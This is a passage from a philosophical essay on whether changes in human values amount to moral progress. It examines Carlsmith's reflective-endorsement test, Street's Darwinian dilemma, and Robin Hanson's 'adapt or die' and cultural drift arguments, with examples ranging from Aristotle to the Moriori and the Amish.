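People do not fully approve of the present, which is an important complication that the table leaves out. Many who eat meat are uneasy about how farms treat animals, and few countries live up to their own constitutions. Our practice falls short of our ideals, and it may fall even further short of what we would think after more reflection. An anti-realist who used those more considered values as the standard might place that standard at 55 or 60. The peak would then lie in the future, even if there is no truth independent of what people think.

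Duvenaud allows for this. He would lock in only something larger and more abstract than short-term details, and he counts a desire for continued moral progress among the values to preserve, if people have it. But he also says that we want value lock-in by definition, because it is unclear in what sense a value is yours if you are OK with its changing. That seems too strong. A person can think it good in itself that criminals suffer in proportion to their crimes, and still want to give up that belief if it turns out to depend on a confusion. The same person might be appalled at the idea of losing it to an advertising campaign, because they care about how their values change as well as whether they do.

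### Would the ancestors have approved?

Carlsmith proposes a better test, which is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. This tests *endorsement on reflection*, the approval a person would give after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Changes can fail it because the people judging them were not shaped by them. The future full of suffering passes the gladness test but fails this one, since we would not approve of it no matter how long we thought about it.

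His example is Aristotle. On a traditional view, if we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and why nobody is by nature someone else's property, he would come to agree. If he had prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

Aristotle's *Politics* gives this view some support because it defends slavery partly with factual claims. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, able to follow reasoning but not to deliberate for themselves, and better off with a master. He conceded that many actual slaves, such as war captives, might not be slaves by nature. He also remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machines now do that weaving, and we know a great deal about what former slaves and their descendants have done with their freedom. If Aristotle learned all this, he would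 lose most of his case for slavery.

He might look for another one, though. He thought the best life required leisure, and he looked down on people who worked with their hands for pay. A man with those ideals and a modern education could give up slavery and still find our belief in equality absurd.

Hanson expects the ancients to object to much more than our rejection of slavery. In Lantz's paraphrase, they would deplore that we no longer worship their gods or respect family lineages and elders. They would also deplore that we talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, care more about romance than about devotion to family, and are more promiscuous. Many of them would also dislike the way we command and destroy nature.

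Mowshowitz is more optimistic. He thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and see a lot of good in our world, including long lives, less disease and better houses. Hanson wants to set those aside as gains in power, not changes in values. Even on values, Mowshowitz expects most people from the past would endorse most of ours on reflection, including our view of slavery. In reply to the list, he says most of the old attitudes were necessary for prosperity and social order. If so, their value was largely instrumental, and an ancient who saw that we manage without them might not miss them much.

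This reply works better for some items than for others. It fits worship that people kept up for its benefits, and respect for elders when old people's memories were a village's only records. It fits family lineage less well. A Roman senator who kept wax masks of his ancestors in the hall surely knew how useful a famous name was, but he may also have cared about it for its own sake. It is hard to think of a fact that would show him he was wrong to care.

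Some of the changes might even be moral progress. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell devote a chapter, *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, to moral rules that forbid things for no good reason. Such rules can limit people's lives even after the law and the neighbours have stopped enforcing them, because people still feel bound by them in conscience. The chapter counts getting rid of these rules as an important type of moral progress, at least for anyone whose idea of progress gives value to liberty. Much of the promiscuity and self-indulgence that Hanson complains about might reflect this kind of progress. But the judges include a Greek patriarch who gave little value to his daughter's liberty, and he would not accept that liberty matters to progress.

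"The ancients" included women, slaves and younger sons, but most of the surviving books are by men with property. If we could ask everyone, the verdict on authority and family devotion would differ from the one in those books, though perhaps by less than we would like. Former slaves in Rome often bought slaves of their own, so people could hate being slaves without objecting to slavery.

We can also mistake habit for reflection. In another of Lantz's conversations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the modern world and immediately accepts that women are men's intellectual equals and that racism is bad. Aaronson finds the speed implausible, but suggests that our world might come to seem ordinary to Plato after ten years. It might, but people get used to a great deal in ten years, especially if they want to fit in. If getting used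 to a society counts as endorsing it, then any society that can keep its visitors long enough will pass, and we are back with the gladness test. Plato's approval should count only if facts and arguments persuade him, preferably before he has to live in our society.

Hanson replied that many people would expect Plato's eventual approval only because he is human like us, and would not expect it from very different minds. If they are right, Plato's approval would be evidence about human values within a fairly familiar range. Similarly, Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC, but he attributes this to how biological humans work and does not conclude that most possible futures would be good.

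Nobody can run Carlsmith's test on Aristotle, and when we guess the result, we are likely to make him sound like us. The nearest real evidence comes from people who changed sides. John Newton, for example, captained slave ships and later campaigned against the slave trade, so he had held both outlooks. But a few converts don't show what a whole society would have thought, and people have also converted to very bad causes.

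### Carlsmith's dilemma

Hanson has a particular problem with this test because he thinks that argument does little to change values. Carlsmith turns that into a dilemma.

If reasoning did lead from Greek values to ours, then the Greeks would endorse our values on reflection, and they would have been mistaken to prevent the change. But this is a precedent only for accepting changes that come from better reasoning. It does not cover value drift, which Hanson expects more of.

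Suppose that reasoning played little part in the change from the Greeks' values to ours, and that our values would horrify the Greeks even on reflection. If we follow the Greeks' example and leave the future's values alone, we should expect those values to horrify us on reflection too. Carlsmith questions why this would be good. The possibility that the new values might be objectively better doesn't answer him, because if careful reflection would reveal the moral truth to us, then a future that horrifies us after such reflection really is horrifying.

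Hanson can reply that people might endorse a change even if reasoning didn't cause it. Contraception changed sexual morality without the help of argument. Yet a Greek father who guarded his daughters because an illegitimate child would have ruined them might be less strict if he learned about the pill. The argument from precedent badly needs examples like this, but one example doesn't establish a pattern. Before expecting more, we would want to know why drift should tend to produce values that earlier people could accept, and whether that cause will last.

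He could also say that the Greeks' horror would be mistaken even after reflection, and that ours might be too. This is consistent, but it undermines the argument from precedent, which depends on our approval of our own values. If careful reflection is that unreliable, we have little reason to trust that approval.

Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, even setting aside our wealth. He is also somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, though that concerns how we may treat them, not whether their values would be good.

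### Does history show moral progress?

Buchanan and Powell's theory could explain why some unplanned changes turn out well. They distinguish *exclusivist* morality, which keeps moral concern mostly within one's own group, from *inclusivist* morality, which extends it to outsiders. In their account, early humans lived with frequent disease, scarcity and violence between groups, and evolved to develop exclusivist attitudes when they detected such threats. In safer conditions, people can develop and maintain more inclusive norms. They call inclusivist morality a luxury good because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favourable conditions.

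Suspicion of strangers made sense in the early environment because trusting a dangerous stranger was much more harmful than shunning a harmless one. Suppose that one stranger in twenty is dangerous, and that a group loses 100 units by trusting a dangerous stranger and 2 by shunning a harmless one. A group that trusts everybody loses 5 units per stranger on average, while a group that shuns everybody loses 1.9. Selection would favour people who shunned strangers, though they would be wrong about nineteen in twenty.

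These attitudes can return even when people only believe they are in danger, and leaders can give them that belief. Nazi Germany issued a manual instructing schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule as applying only to "racial comrades". Propagandists called Jews rats and Tutsis cockroaches, which suggested disease as well as inferiority. A false belief in a threat can even become true, because people who fear another group may act with hostility towards it and provoke hostility in return.

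If Buchanan and Powell's theory is right, there has been moral progress, but much of it depended on circumstances. Our approval of past gains is then a reason to expect more where people are safe, healthy and reasonably well off, but not to welcome whatever values spread during a war or a famine. The theory also cannot show by itself that inclusion is an improvement, because it explains what makes inclusive norms spread and decline, and someone who preferred exclusive norms could accept nearly all of that explanation.

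Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the treatment of women have improved. They also cite the World Values Survey, which found that societies generally become more secular and value self-expression more as they industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. But they doubt that people are converging on the right values, and offer three other explanations for the trend. It might be a single large shift that could easily have gone another way, for example if China had had the Industrial Revolution or Germany had won the Second World War. It might be a product of modern economies, which may reward liberal attitudes. Or it might come from globalisation, since countries that think alike find it easier to trade and to avoid war. None of these causes would guarantee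 further progress, and the economic one could push values in a different direction once the economy changed.

The improvement is also less uniform than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. They also mention the rise in imprisonment. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Few people see the absence of these extra people as a moral loss, but that may only show how much we judge progress by our current values.

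Even if something did cause past progress, it may not help with the problems that remain. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but neither chickens nor people who do not exist yet can do this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also caution that people who now agree on things that are useful for almost any goal may disagree once they can pursue their final values more exactly. Someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want can both support a new hospital today. If people had enough power over their own minds, the first might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second could consider a disaster.

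Some agreement is also the result of pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy for decades, until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and what began as outward conformity seems to have become sincere belief. Their agreement with other Americans is not evidence that both groups reasoned their way to the truth.

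People have done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by ten degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. The analogy assumes that reflection does not bring people's moral views together, which a realist might dispute. But the present similarity of people's moral views is poor evidence for either position, because we would expect to see it at this early stage whether or not further reflection would bring those views together.

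Moral disagreement among past societies gives us a better reason to keep our values open to correction than our gladness that values changed. Most of these societies were confident in their views on important moral questions, yet their views conflicted. If there are right answers, most of those societies must have been wrong about something, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. Buchanan and Powell similarly warn against accounts of moral progress that fix its content in advance, because human beings are fallible about what morality requires. This fallibility is a reason to keep listening to arguments and evidence, but not to adopt whichever customs spread fastest, just as a scientist who admits she may be wrong should not choose her theories by fashion.

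### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The appeal to fallibility is most useful if reflection can bring people closer to the truth. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no good explanation of how reflection could do this. She defines realists as people who hold that some truths about value don't depend on our attitudes, even the ones we would have after reflection.

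Street begins with the influence of natural selection. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Street claims that we inherit basic tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, rather than whole moral judgements, and that these tendencies influence our later judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that a situation called for killing another man's children, and our considered morality would probably be different too.

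Realists then have to say how these evolutionary influences are related to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, they must accept that natural selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might get there, but only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist may answer that reflection has corrected our course. Street replies that we reflect on a value by testing it against our other values, which evolution has also shaped. If most of the values we started with were wrong, testing them against each other would not correct them.

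Realists can say instead that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not that reason was real. The feeling linked their situation to a useful response, much as a Venus flytrap's reflex links an insect's touch to closing. Supposing that the parents also perceived an independent moral truth adds nothing to this explanation.

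She argues that anti-realists avoid the problem. They think that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, so they can easily explain why our attitudes match what is valuable. They can still say that people make mistakes. On one such view, someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that judgement after bringing all his values and beliefs into balance with one another.

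Street adds that the dilemma applies to any cause of our values, not just evolution, if its influence is extensive enough and the best explanation of how it works makes no reference to moral truth. If cultural causes such as factories, schools and contraception can explain why Europeans came to hold their present values, a realist who sees moral progress there must either attribute it to luck or show that moral truth played some part in it. The end of slavery may be the realist's best case, because many opponents had learned what happened on the ships and plantations. But an anti-realist can accept that too, because these were ordinary facts about suffering, and they moved people who already cared about suffering.

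Philosophers have defended realism in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that, either way, Street has not added to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced.

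Pain is a natural example for a realist to use, since its badness hardly seems to depend on anyone's opinion. Street answers with another dilemma. If pain is just a type of sensation, a drug might make someone enjoy it, and it is hard to believe that it would still be bad for him in itself. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature that has it dislikes it, its badness depends on an attitude after all. Some realists would accept that and say that moral truth depends on whether a sensation hurts, but not on what we believe about pain.

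Even if these replies succeed, they show at most that evolution need not have kept us from knowing moral truths. A realist who wants to use history as a guide still has to show that a particular change brought our values closer to the truth, and that the next change will have a similar cause.

### What realists and anti-realists can conclude

A realist can treat approval of a past change as some evidence that it was an improvement, if the approval rests on reasons that the earlier people could have recognised. Abolition may meet this condition. This gives the realist reason to protect what makes such changes possible, such as free argument, accurate information and the chance for mistreated people to be heard, and to avoid fixing today's opinions too firmly, but it does not give the realist reason to accept drift.

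MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there is a true morality, it would probably strike most people as very weird, or even alien. A realist therefore cannot reject a future just because it looks strange at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people who learned the truth might not act on it. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some will avoid learning inconvenient truths. If they don't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, just as many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

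An anti-realist judges a change in values by what he cares about now or, on more sophisticated versions of the view, by what he would care about after reflection, so later people's satisfaction does not by itself give him reason to accept the change. He also has little reason to expect other people's reflection to end where his would. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people can differ in how they reflect as well as in where they start, for example in how much weight they give to simple principles that conflict with strong intuitions. Even two people who wanted only to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best, and on an anti-realist view neither need be making an error.

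The anti-realist can therefore welcome new values, including ones he does not yet hold, as long as he would endorse them on reflection. Reflection could also turn him against them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that when he first imagines another race running the Earth in a thousand years, he may not be bothered, but then he thinks of his children's descendants and wonders on what day they would be killed or replaced. He expects that the more people think about the future, the less willing they will be to leave it to competition. If he is right, they have a reason to refuse a competitive future. They would have a reason to accept it if they came to approve of it instead, and neither reason would depend on what happened to the values of the Greeks.

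## Is "adapt or die" a reason or only a prediction?

Anyone who refuses a competitive future is likely to hear that we must adapt or die. This can mean three things. It can be a prediction that values will disappear unless they help the people who hold them compete. It can be prudential advice that people who want something of theirs to last should change whatever would prevent that. Or it can be a moral claim that whatever survives deserves to. Duvenaud accepts the prediction and rejects the moral claim, and these positions are consistent.

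The slogan also doesn't specify whether a person, a family line or a value will die. People die however well they adapt. A family line can last for thousands of years while its members' values change completely. A value can outlast the families that first held it if other people's children adopt it. Christian monks, for example, have maintained celibacy for about 1,700 years by recruiting from families that did not practise it.

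The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had to choose between fighting to survive and keeping their law against killing people. They had followed this law, laid down by an ancestor named Nunuku, for centuries. In 1835 about 900 armed Māori arrived from the mainland and began to claim the land. The Moriori held a council, where some argued that Nunuku's law no longer suited their situation. According to the historian Michael King, two chiefs answered that the law was a moral duty and had never been a means of survival. The Moriori did not fight. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and of about 1,700 Moriori, only about 100 were left in the 1860s. Their descendants still honour Nunuku's law. Fighting might have saved more lives, but the law might not have survived.

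### How fast a slower group disappears

Small differences in growth add up over centuries. Suppose two groups start with equal numbers, and one grows continuously at a rate one percentage point a year higher than the other. After t years, the slower group's share of the total is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(0.01t))

where e is about 2.718. After 100 years the exponent is 1, so the share is 1/3.718, or about 27 per cent. After 200 years it is 12 per cent, and after 500 years 0.7 per cent. Only the difference between the rates matters, so the shares are the same whether the groups grow at 1 and 2 per cent a year or shrink at 2 and 1 per cent.

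The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, that nobody moves between the groups and that the groups don't run into a shared limit, such as a shortage of land. Birth rates rarely stay constant for even a century. American women had about seven children each in 1800, just over two in the 1930s, nearly four in the late 1950s and fewer than two today.

Conversion can completely cancel a difference in growth rates. If two groups are the same size and one grows one percentage point faster a year, they will stay equal in size if one in 200 members of the faster group joins the slower one each year. The faster group loses half a point of growth and the slower group gains half a point. Values often spread between families much faster than this.

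The slower-growing group may not be dying if the two groups don't share a limit on their growth. If it grows at 1 per cent a year and its rival at 2 per cent, after 500 years it will be a tiny minority but have 148 times as many members as it had at the start. If food kept the total population at its original size and the shortage affected both groups equally, the slower group would have the same share of the total, but only about 1.3 per cent of its original numbers.

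Hanson applies this kind of reasoning to the Amish, a strict Christian group in North America who have large families and limit their use of modern technology. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical post, quotes a 2024 talk in which he said that the Amish and Mennonites double every twenty years and would dominate in a few centuries. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would need a little over 14 doublings, or 286 years, to reach today's world population of about eight billion. Long before then, they would run out of farmland and have to supply the hospitals, roads and armies that other people now provide. They might manage this, but they would probably have to give up the way of life that makes them Amish.

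Even a correct prediction would not make adapting right. If honest shopkeepers are going to go bankrupt, a shopkeeper has reason to consider that, but it does not justify cheating customers.

### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", came closer to the moral claim. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that conduct becomes more evolved as it does more to lengthen and enrich life, for oneself, one's children and other people, and that good conduct is the relatively more evolved kind. He expected evolution to lead to peaceful industrial societies whose members would enjoy helping one another. But he opposed state aid to the poor, partly because he thought it interfered with a process that improved the species.

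T. H. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's leading public defender, attacked this way of thinking in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He pointed out that the fittest are not always the best, because fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Evolution might explain why people have both kind and cruel tendencies, but a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence.

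In an introduction he added the next year, Huxley compared society to a walled garden. A gardener pulls up weeds and gives each plant space and water, so plants that would lose the competition outside can live there. If the gardener stops, the wild plants return within a few years. Huxley thought a society would be insecure too. If its people kept multiplying, shortages would bring the struggle back, and he doubted that anyone was wise enough to decide who should have children. In the very long run he expected nature to win. He accepted much of the prediction but still rejected the moral claim.

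The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to the step from "more evolved" to "good". In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that if "good" simply meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But people can ask this and disagree about the answer. Moore called the attempt to define goodness in such terms the *naturalistic fallacy*. He was not sure how far Spencer committed it, since Spencer also said that life is good only if it contains more pleasure than pain, which suggests that he really valued pleasure.

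Moore's argument is weaker than it looks. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Hanson also replies, in his blog post *Neo Social Darwinism*, that this criticism counts no more against evolutionary ethics than against any other concrete claim about what has moral value. He is right that the same argument would trouble someone who defined "good" as "causing the greatest happiness". But a utilitarian can give up the definition and still say why happiness matters, by pointing to what it is like to be happy or miserable. It is much harder to say what is good about lasting a long time, since harmful things such as smallpox have lasted for thousands of years.

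The philosopher Agnes Callard raised a related difficulty on Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with Hanson. She accepted that evolution can explain our desires and inclinations, but doubted that we could inherit purposes from it, because a purpose is some good that an action is meant to achieve. A father who wants to feed his children can see that feeding them is worthwhile without knowing anything about evolution.

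### Advice for people who want something to last

Hanson mostly defends "adapt or die" as prudential advice. He argues that if you want to promote something long after your death, you have to promote things now that either last until then or bring about other things that do. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts, so you should use it to work out how to do this. He says this treats selection as a means and leaves you free to choose your ends.

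The advice matters only to people who care about the distant future, and Hanson concedes that few people care much about what happens after they die, especially if it won't affect their children or grandchildren. He compares those who care only about the present to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and will probably be dead in a few months. But a woman who doesn't mind what people believe in the year 2500 loses nothing she wants, while the addict loses years of his own life.

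Hanson also concedes that, for most goals, evolutionary considerations will influence your strategy so much that evolving well will come to seem like an ultimate end. People are bad at telling their ends from very powerful means, which is a good reason to be careful with his advice. For example, a religious order that starts recruiting to spread its teaching, then changes that teaching to attract recruits, has failed at its original aim.

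Hanson argues that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, because they invite retaliation and turn possible allies into enemies. But he says he cannot guarantee that it will never recommend them. Someone whose values include not murdering people can use his analysis and still refuse to follow it if it recommends murder.

### Loyalty to a lineage

In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asked Mowshowitz to choose between identifying with his present features and identifying with a lineage, whose later members would count as his successes even if they were rather different from him. Hanson's intuition is that creatures loyal to their lineage will win out over those loyal to their present form, because whoever is willing to adapt is by definition more adaptive.

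That does not follow from the definition. A family can be eager to change and change in a way that ruins it. The Amish are also an awkward case for Hanson, because he expects them to inherit the world, yet they resist change about as much as any group alive. He could answer that selection doesn't need anyone to be flexible. If enough groups are stubborn about different things, some will happen to suit the conditions and grow. This saves the prediction but weakens the advice, since a group might do better by staying as it is and hoping that it suits the conditions.

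In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson applies the word "descendant" to anything that you cause to resemble you and that tends to cause more things like itself. By this definition, if you write a novel that leads other people to write similar novels, those people and their books are partly your descendants. He argues that the machines we train are partly our descendants too. A reader replied that people care about their children because of instincts and traditions that have nothing to do with this definition, so calling other things descendants doesn't extend that concern to them.

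*A lot of people want kids*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that most people care about love, friendship, family and perhaps passing on some of their traits, but not about genetic fitness for its own sake. When a technology such as contraception has given them more of what they like but reduced their fitness somewhat, they have used it. Few people, then, are loyal to a lineage in Hanson's sense.

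In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson describes an extreme form of this loyalty. You could see yourself as above all a product of natural selection, with continuing to win as your core value. You would then regard anything about you that didn't help your descendants to be selected as a random error, and want to remove it. Someone who thought this way could never lose a value he cared about by adapting, because he would stop caring about any value as soon as it got in the way. "Adapt or die" would be excellent advice for him, although following it would preserve very little of who he is.

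### Fertile factions

Hanson thinks some of our loyalties make more evolutionary sense than others. Everyone shows *partiality*, giving extra weight to some people or things because of a relation to them. In *Fertile Factions*, he calls a faction "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another) than the rest of the population does. Helping your nation, religion or profession probably helps your genes or memes spread, so selection could have favoured such loyalties.

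Other factions are infertile, meaning that favouring them doesn't generally help you spread your genes. Your own sex is one example, since both sexes are needed for reproduction and stay roughly equal in number. Your own generation is another, because later generations carry your genes and memes too. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson drew the moral that natural selection doesn't reward favouring your own generation and generally rewards creatures for favouring their descendants, even very different ones.

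Hanson is especially critical of factions that resist expansion. Suppose people on Earth banned emigration into space because they feared that the emigrants' descendants would outnumber and outproduce their own. Hanson argues that because everyone's genes are still on Earth, the ban would help only those who expected their families to do worse than average in space. He says the same of people who would oppose creating children with mirror-image biochemistry, whom ordinary diseases could not infect.

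Readers found exceptions. One pointed out that a policy that enriches you and your children at the expense of everyone alive in a hundred years could still spread your genes, because the people left in the wasteland would be your descendants. Another suggested that people who stand by any group they belong to show others that they make good allies. Mowshowitz had a better reason to worry about emigrants. He feared they might give up music and art, grow powerful and come back, and he would object to losing the music whether or not his genes survived.

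Hanson suspects that evolution gave us loyalties to particular fertile factions, and that we turned them into a general habit of siding with whoever resembles us. He compares this to sex, where evolution favoured the fertile kind and people came to enjoy many infertile kinds too. But the comparison weakens his argument, because very few people who learn why sex evolved give up contraception, and most see no mistake to correct. Someone could likewise learn that partiality to her own generation's values is an evolutionary accident and keep it. Hanson ends by asking whether we really want to promote infertile factions, and anyone could answer yes.

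### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson used to write about value change as something normal that we would have to live with. He now thinks that recent changes in values threaten our civilisation. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says his concern began with falling birth rates, which alarmed him because standard models of economic growth imply that innovation slows to a stop if population declines. He then found about half a dozen cultural trends that were lowering fertility, wondered why so many had gone in the same direction at once, and concluded that we have broken cultural evolution.

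He distinguishes features that people can vary on their own from features that a whole culture has to share. A firm can try a new machine without asking anybody, but hardly any country lets people sell their kidneys, so almost nobody can find out how well a society that allows it works. Individuals and firms still experiment with technology, and it improves quickly. Shared norms about marriage, schooling or death can improve through selection only if there are many cultures and the badly adapted ones shrink or disappear.

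Hanson pictures a cloud of points trying to stay inside a moving region where life goes well. Each point is a culture. Four conditions decide whether some of the points keep up, and he thinks that all four have become worse since 1700:

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, and a single culture shared by the world's elites |
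| Strength of selection | War, famine and disease often finished off a culture with harmful customs | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility do most of the selecting |
| Change in circumstances | The world economy doubled about every thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty years |
| Change from within | Each generation tried to live as the last one had | Activists win admiration for changing norms |

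He supports the emphasis on whole cultures with two comparisons. More of today's species descend from life in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, than from life in large open ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. Both suggest that competition between groups matters a lot, but habitats and industries are very different from cultural practices such as marriage customs.

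The picture of 1700 may also be too favourable. If circumstances changed substantially every thousand years, and groups died out at the rate estimated from New Guinea, selection through group extinction could have established only one or two customs before they went out of date. Hanson's argument works only if neighbouring groups copied or absorbed one another much faster than that.

In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, Hanson predicts that the dominant civilisation will decline and that groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) will replace it in a few centuries. His interviewer later wrote *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, in which he accepted much of the diagnosis but doubted the collapse. The United Nations projects that world population will peak around 2080, and nobody can extend that projection another century or two with much confidence. Charles Jones, the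 economist whose model Hanson cites, said that its results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think that universities and other institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answered that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but he allows that cheap machines as capable as humans could keep innovation going if they came soon enough.

His proposals have become more demanding as easier ones have failed to convince him. He invented *futarchy*, a form of government in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. He had hoped that giving it a goal such as colonising space could prevent collapse without anyone having to value adaptation. He later decided this was insufficient because elites would reject market advice that offended their morals. He based that conclusion partly on the fact that five language models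 predicted the same thing, which is thin evidence. He now says that cultural elites need to look more favourably on "Social Darwinist" values, and he doubts that they will.

If the theory is right, it weakens the argument from precedent, which treats the next change in our values as more of what has always happened. Hanson thinks that selection once filtered changes in shared norms but now barely does, so the past few centuries are unlike the millennia before them. On the Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he added that changes in values usually end a fight between factions, and that the winners tell stories about why everyone should be pleased (from the show's rough *Transcript of EP 235*). He asked how far we can trust those stories. Carlsmith could likewise ask how far we can trust our gladness that the Greeks lost control of the future.

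### Who loses if the Amish win?

The critical post about the 2024 talk asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If a badly adapted culture dies out and better-adapted ones replace it, selection is working as it should. Hanson urges people to look at culture from the outside, yet he objects from the inside to the Amish future, saying it would be less liberal and less innovative and would throw away precious things. The post questions why he needs a theory of cultural evolution to make these complaints.

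Another critic has noticed that Hanson sounds more worried about a world of Amish and Orthodox Jews than about other futures with alien values. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Grace that he would accept an expanding civilisation even if its members were very weird and had very different values from ours. It seems strange to accept unimaginable descendants but mourn a future of Amish people, who have human bodies, love their children and read the Bible.

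Hanson has fairly good answers. He says the decline seems tragic to him because he values features of our present culture, especially open inquiry, and he doesn't claim to be neutral. The theory is still useful to him because it explains why so many trends went wrong together and why fixing them one at a time may not work.

He could also appeal to his view that some descendants are more worth supporting than others. He favours those who inherit more of our features, need our help, do least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. By this standard, an insular group that ended open inquiry and stayed on Earth might deserve less support than much stranger beings who kept inquiring and expanding.

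This makes Hanson consistent, but it brings him close to the people he criticises. They too would refuse a future without what they value most, and they disagree with him about which futures those are. He can't dismiss their objection as a mistaken loyalty to their present form while asking for help to protect open inquiry.

The interviewer's first reaction was that an Amish future didn't sound so bad. He pointed out that many of his most curious friends have recent ancestors in insular groups with large families. If children leave such groups in every generation, open inquiry may come back without anyone planning it. He also suggested that if Hanson mainly wants to carry truth-seeking through a dark age, he could build monasteries, as people did during the last one.

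### Is cultural change adaptive?

According to Econlib's *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*, Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein hold that we should presume any burdensome and long-lasting cultural trait to be adaptive. This is a reasonable first guess, because a burdensome custom that did nothing for a group should have put it at a disadvantage. But a custom can also last because the group never met a better-adapted neighbour, or because the custom came with something else that was useful. Even a custom that was once adaptive may no longer be. Hanson himself describes our world as barely subject to selection, so we have little reason to think that whatever is spreading now will help its carriers survive.

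"Adapt" is therefore poor advice if it means "go along with the way things are changing". Hanson agrees. In *Yay Adaptivist Activists*, he calls for a movement to resist changes in values that are unlikely to be adaptive, and to persuade older people to defer less to the young. He estimates that the older generation has won only about 2 per cent of cultural conflicts over the past century or so. (That may leave out causes that the young took up and then dropped themselves, such as Maoism and communal living.)

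He proposes an "ancestor test" for which changes to trust. A change is more plausibly adaptive if we could have persuaded our ancestors of a century or two ago to make it as a better way to achieve their own values. In his sample of 25 large activist movements of the past two centuries, 17 mainly argued for a change in values, and 5 relied on new knowledge about the world. He also distrusts some campaigns that pointed to changed circumstances, including the one against smoking, because he thinks our ancestors would not have supported them in our situation. That seems doubtful for smoking, since a Victorian doctor would probably have taken the figures on lung cancer seriously.

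The ancestor test is close to Carlsmith's question about whether the Greeks would have endorsed our values on reflection, and it is a better guide to what ancestors would endorse than to what is adaptive. Farming was among the most adaptive changes in history, but Assadi thinks most foragers would have decided against it. Their descendants could have applied the test, rejected farming and lost their land to farmers who didn't apply it. The test would also approve many things that lower the birth rate, such as pensions and safer childhoods, because our great-grandparents would have welcomed them.

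By 2026 Hanson was arguing that cultural evolution now works so badly that conscious analysis has become an unusually good way to find out what is adaptive, compared with following inherited values and instincts. This may be true in obvious cases. We can see without a theory that a group with one child per couple and no converts will shrink. But if selection no longer corrects a culture's mistakes, it also doesn't correct mistaken theories about what is adaptive. Someone who redesigned marriage to suit the next three centuries couldn't find out in their lifetime whether it had worked.

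### Giving up a value in order to survive

People who give up a value in order to survive may save themselves or their lineage, but not the value. Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen. If Hanson's culture copied this to raise its birth rate, it might last longer, but its universities and open inquiry would suffer. Someone who cared about the culture only for its open inquiry would have no reason to recommend the change.

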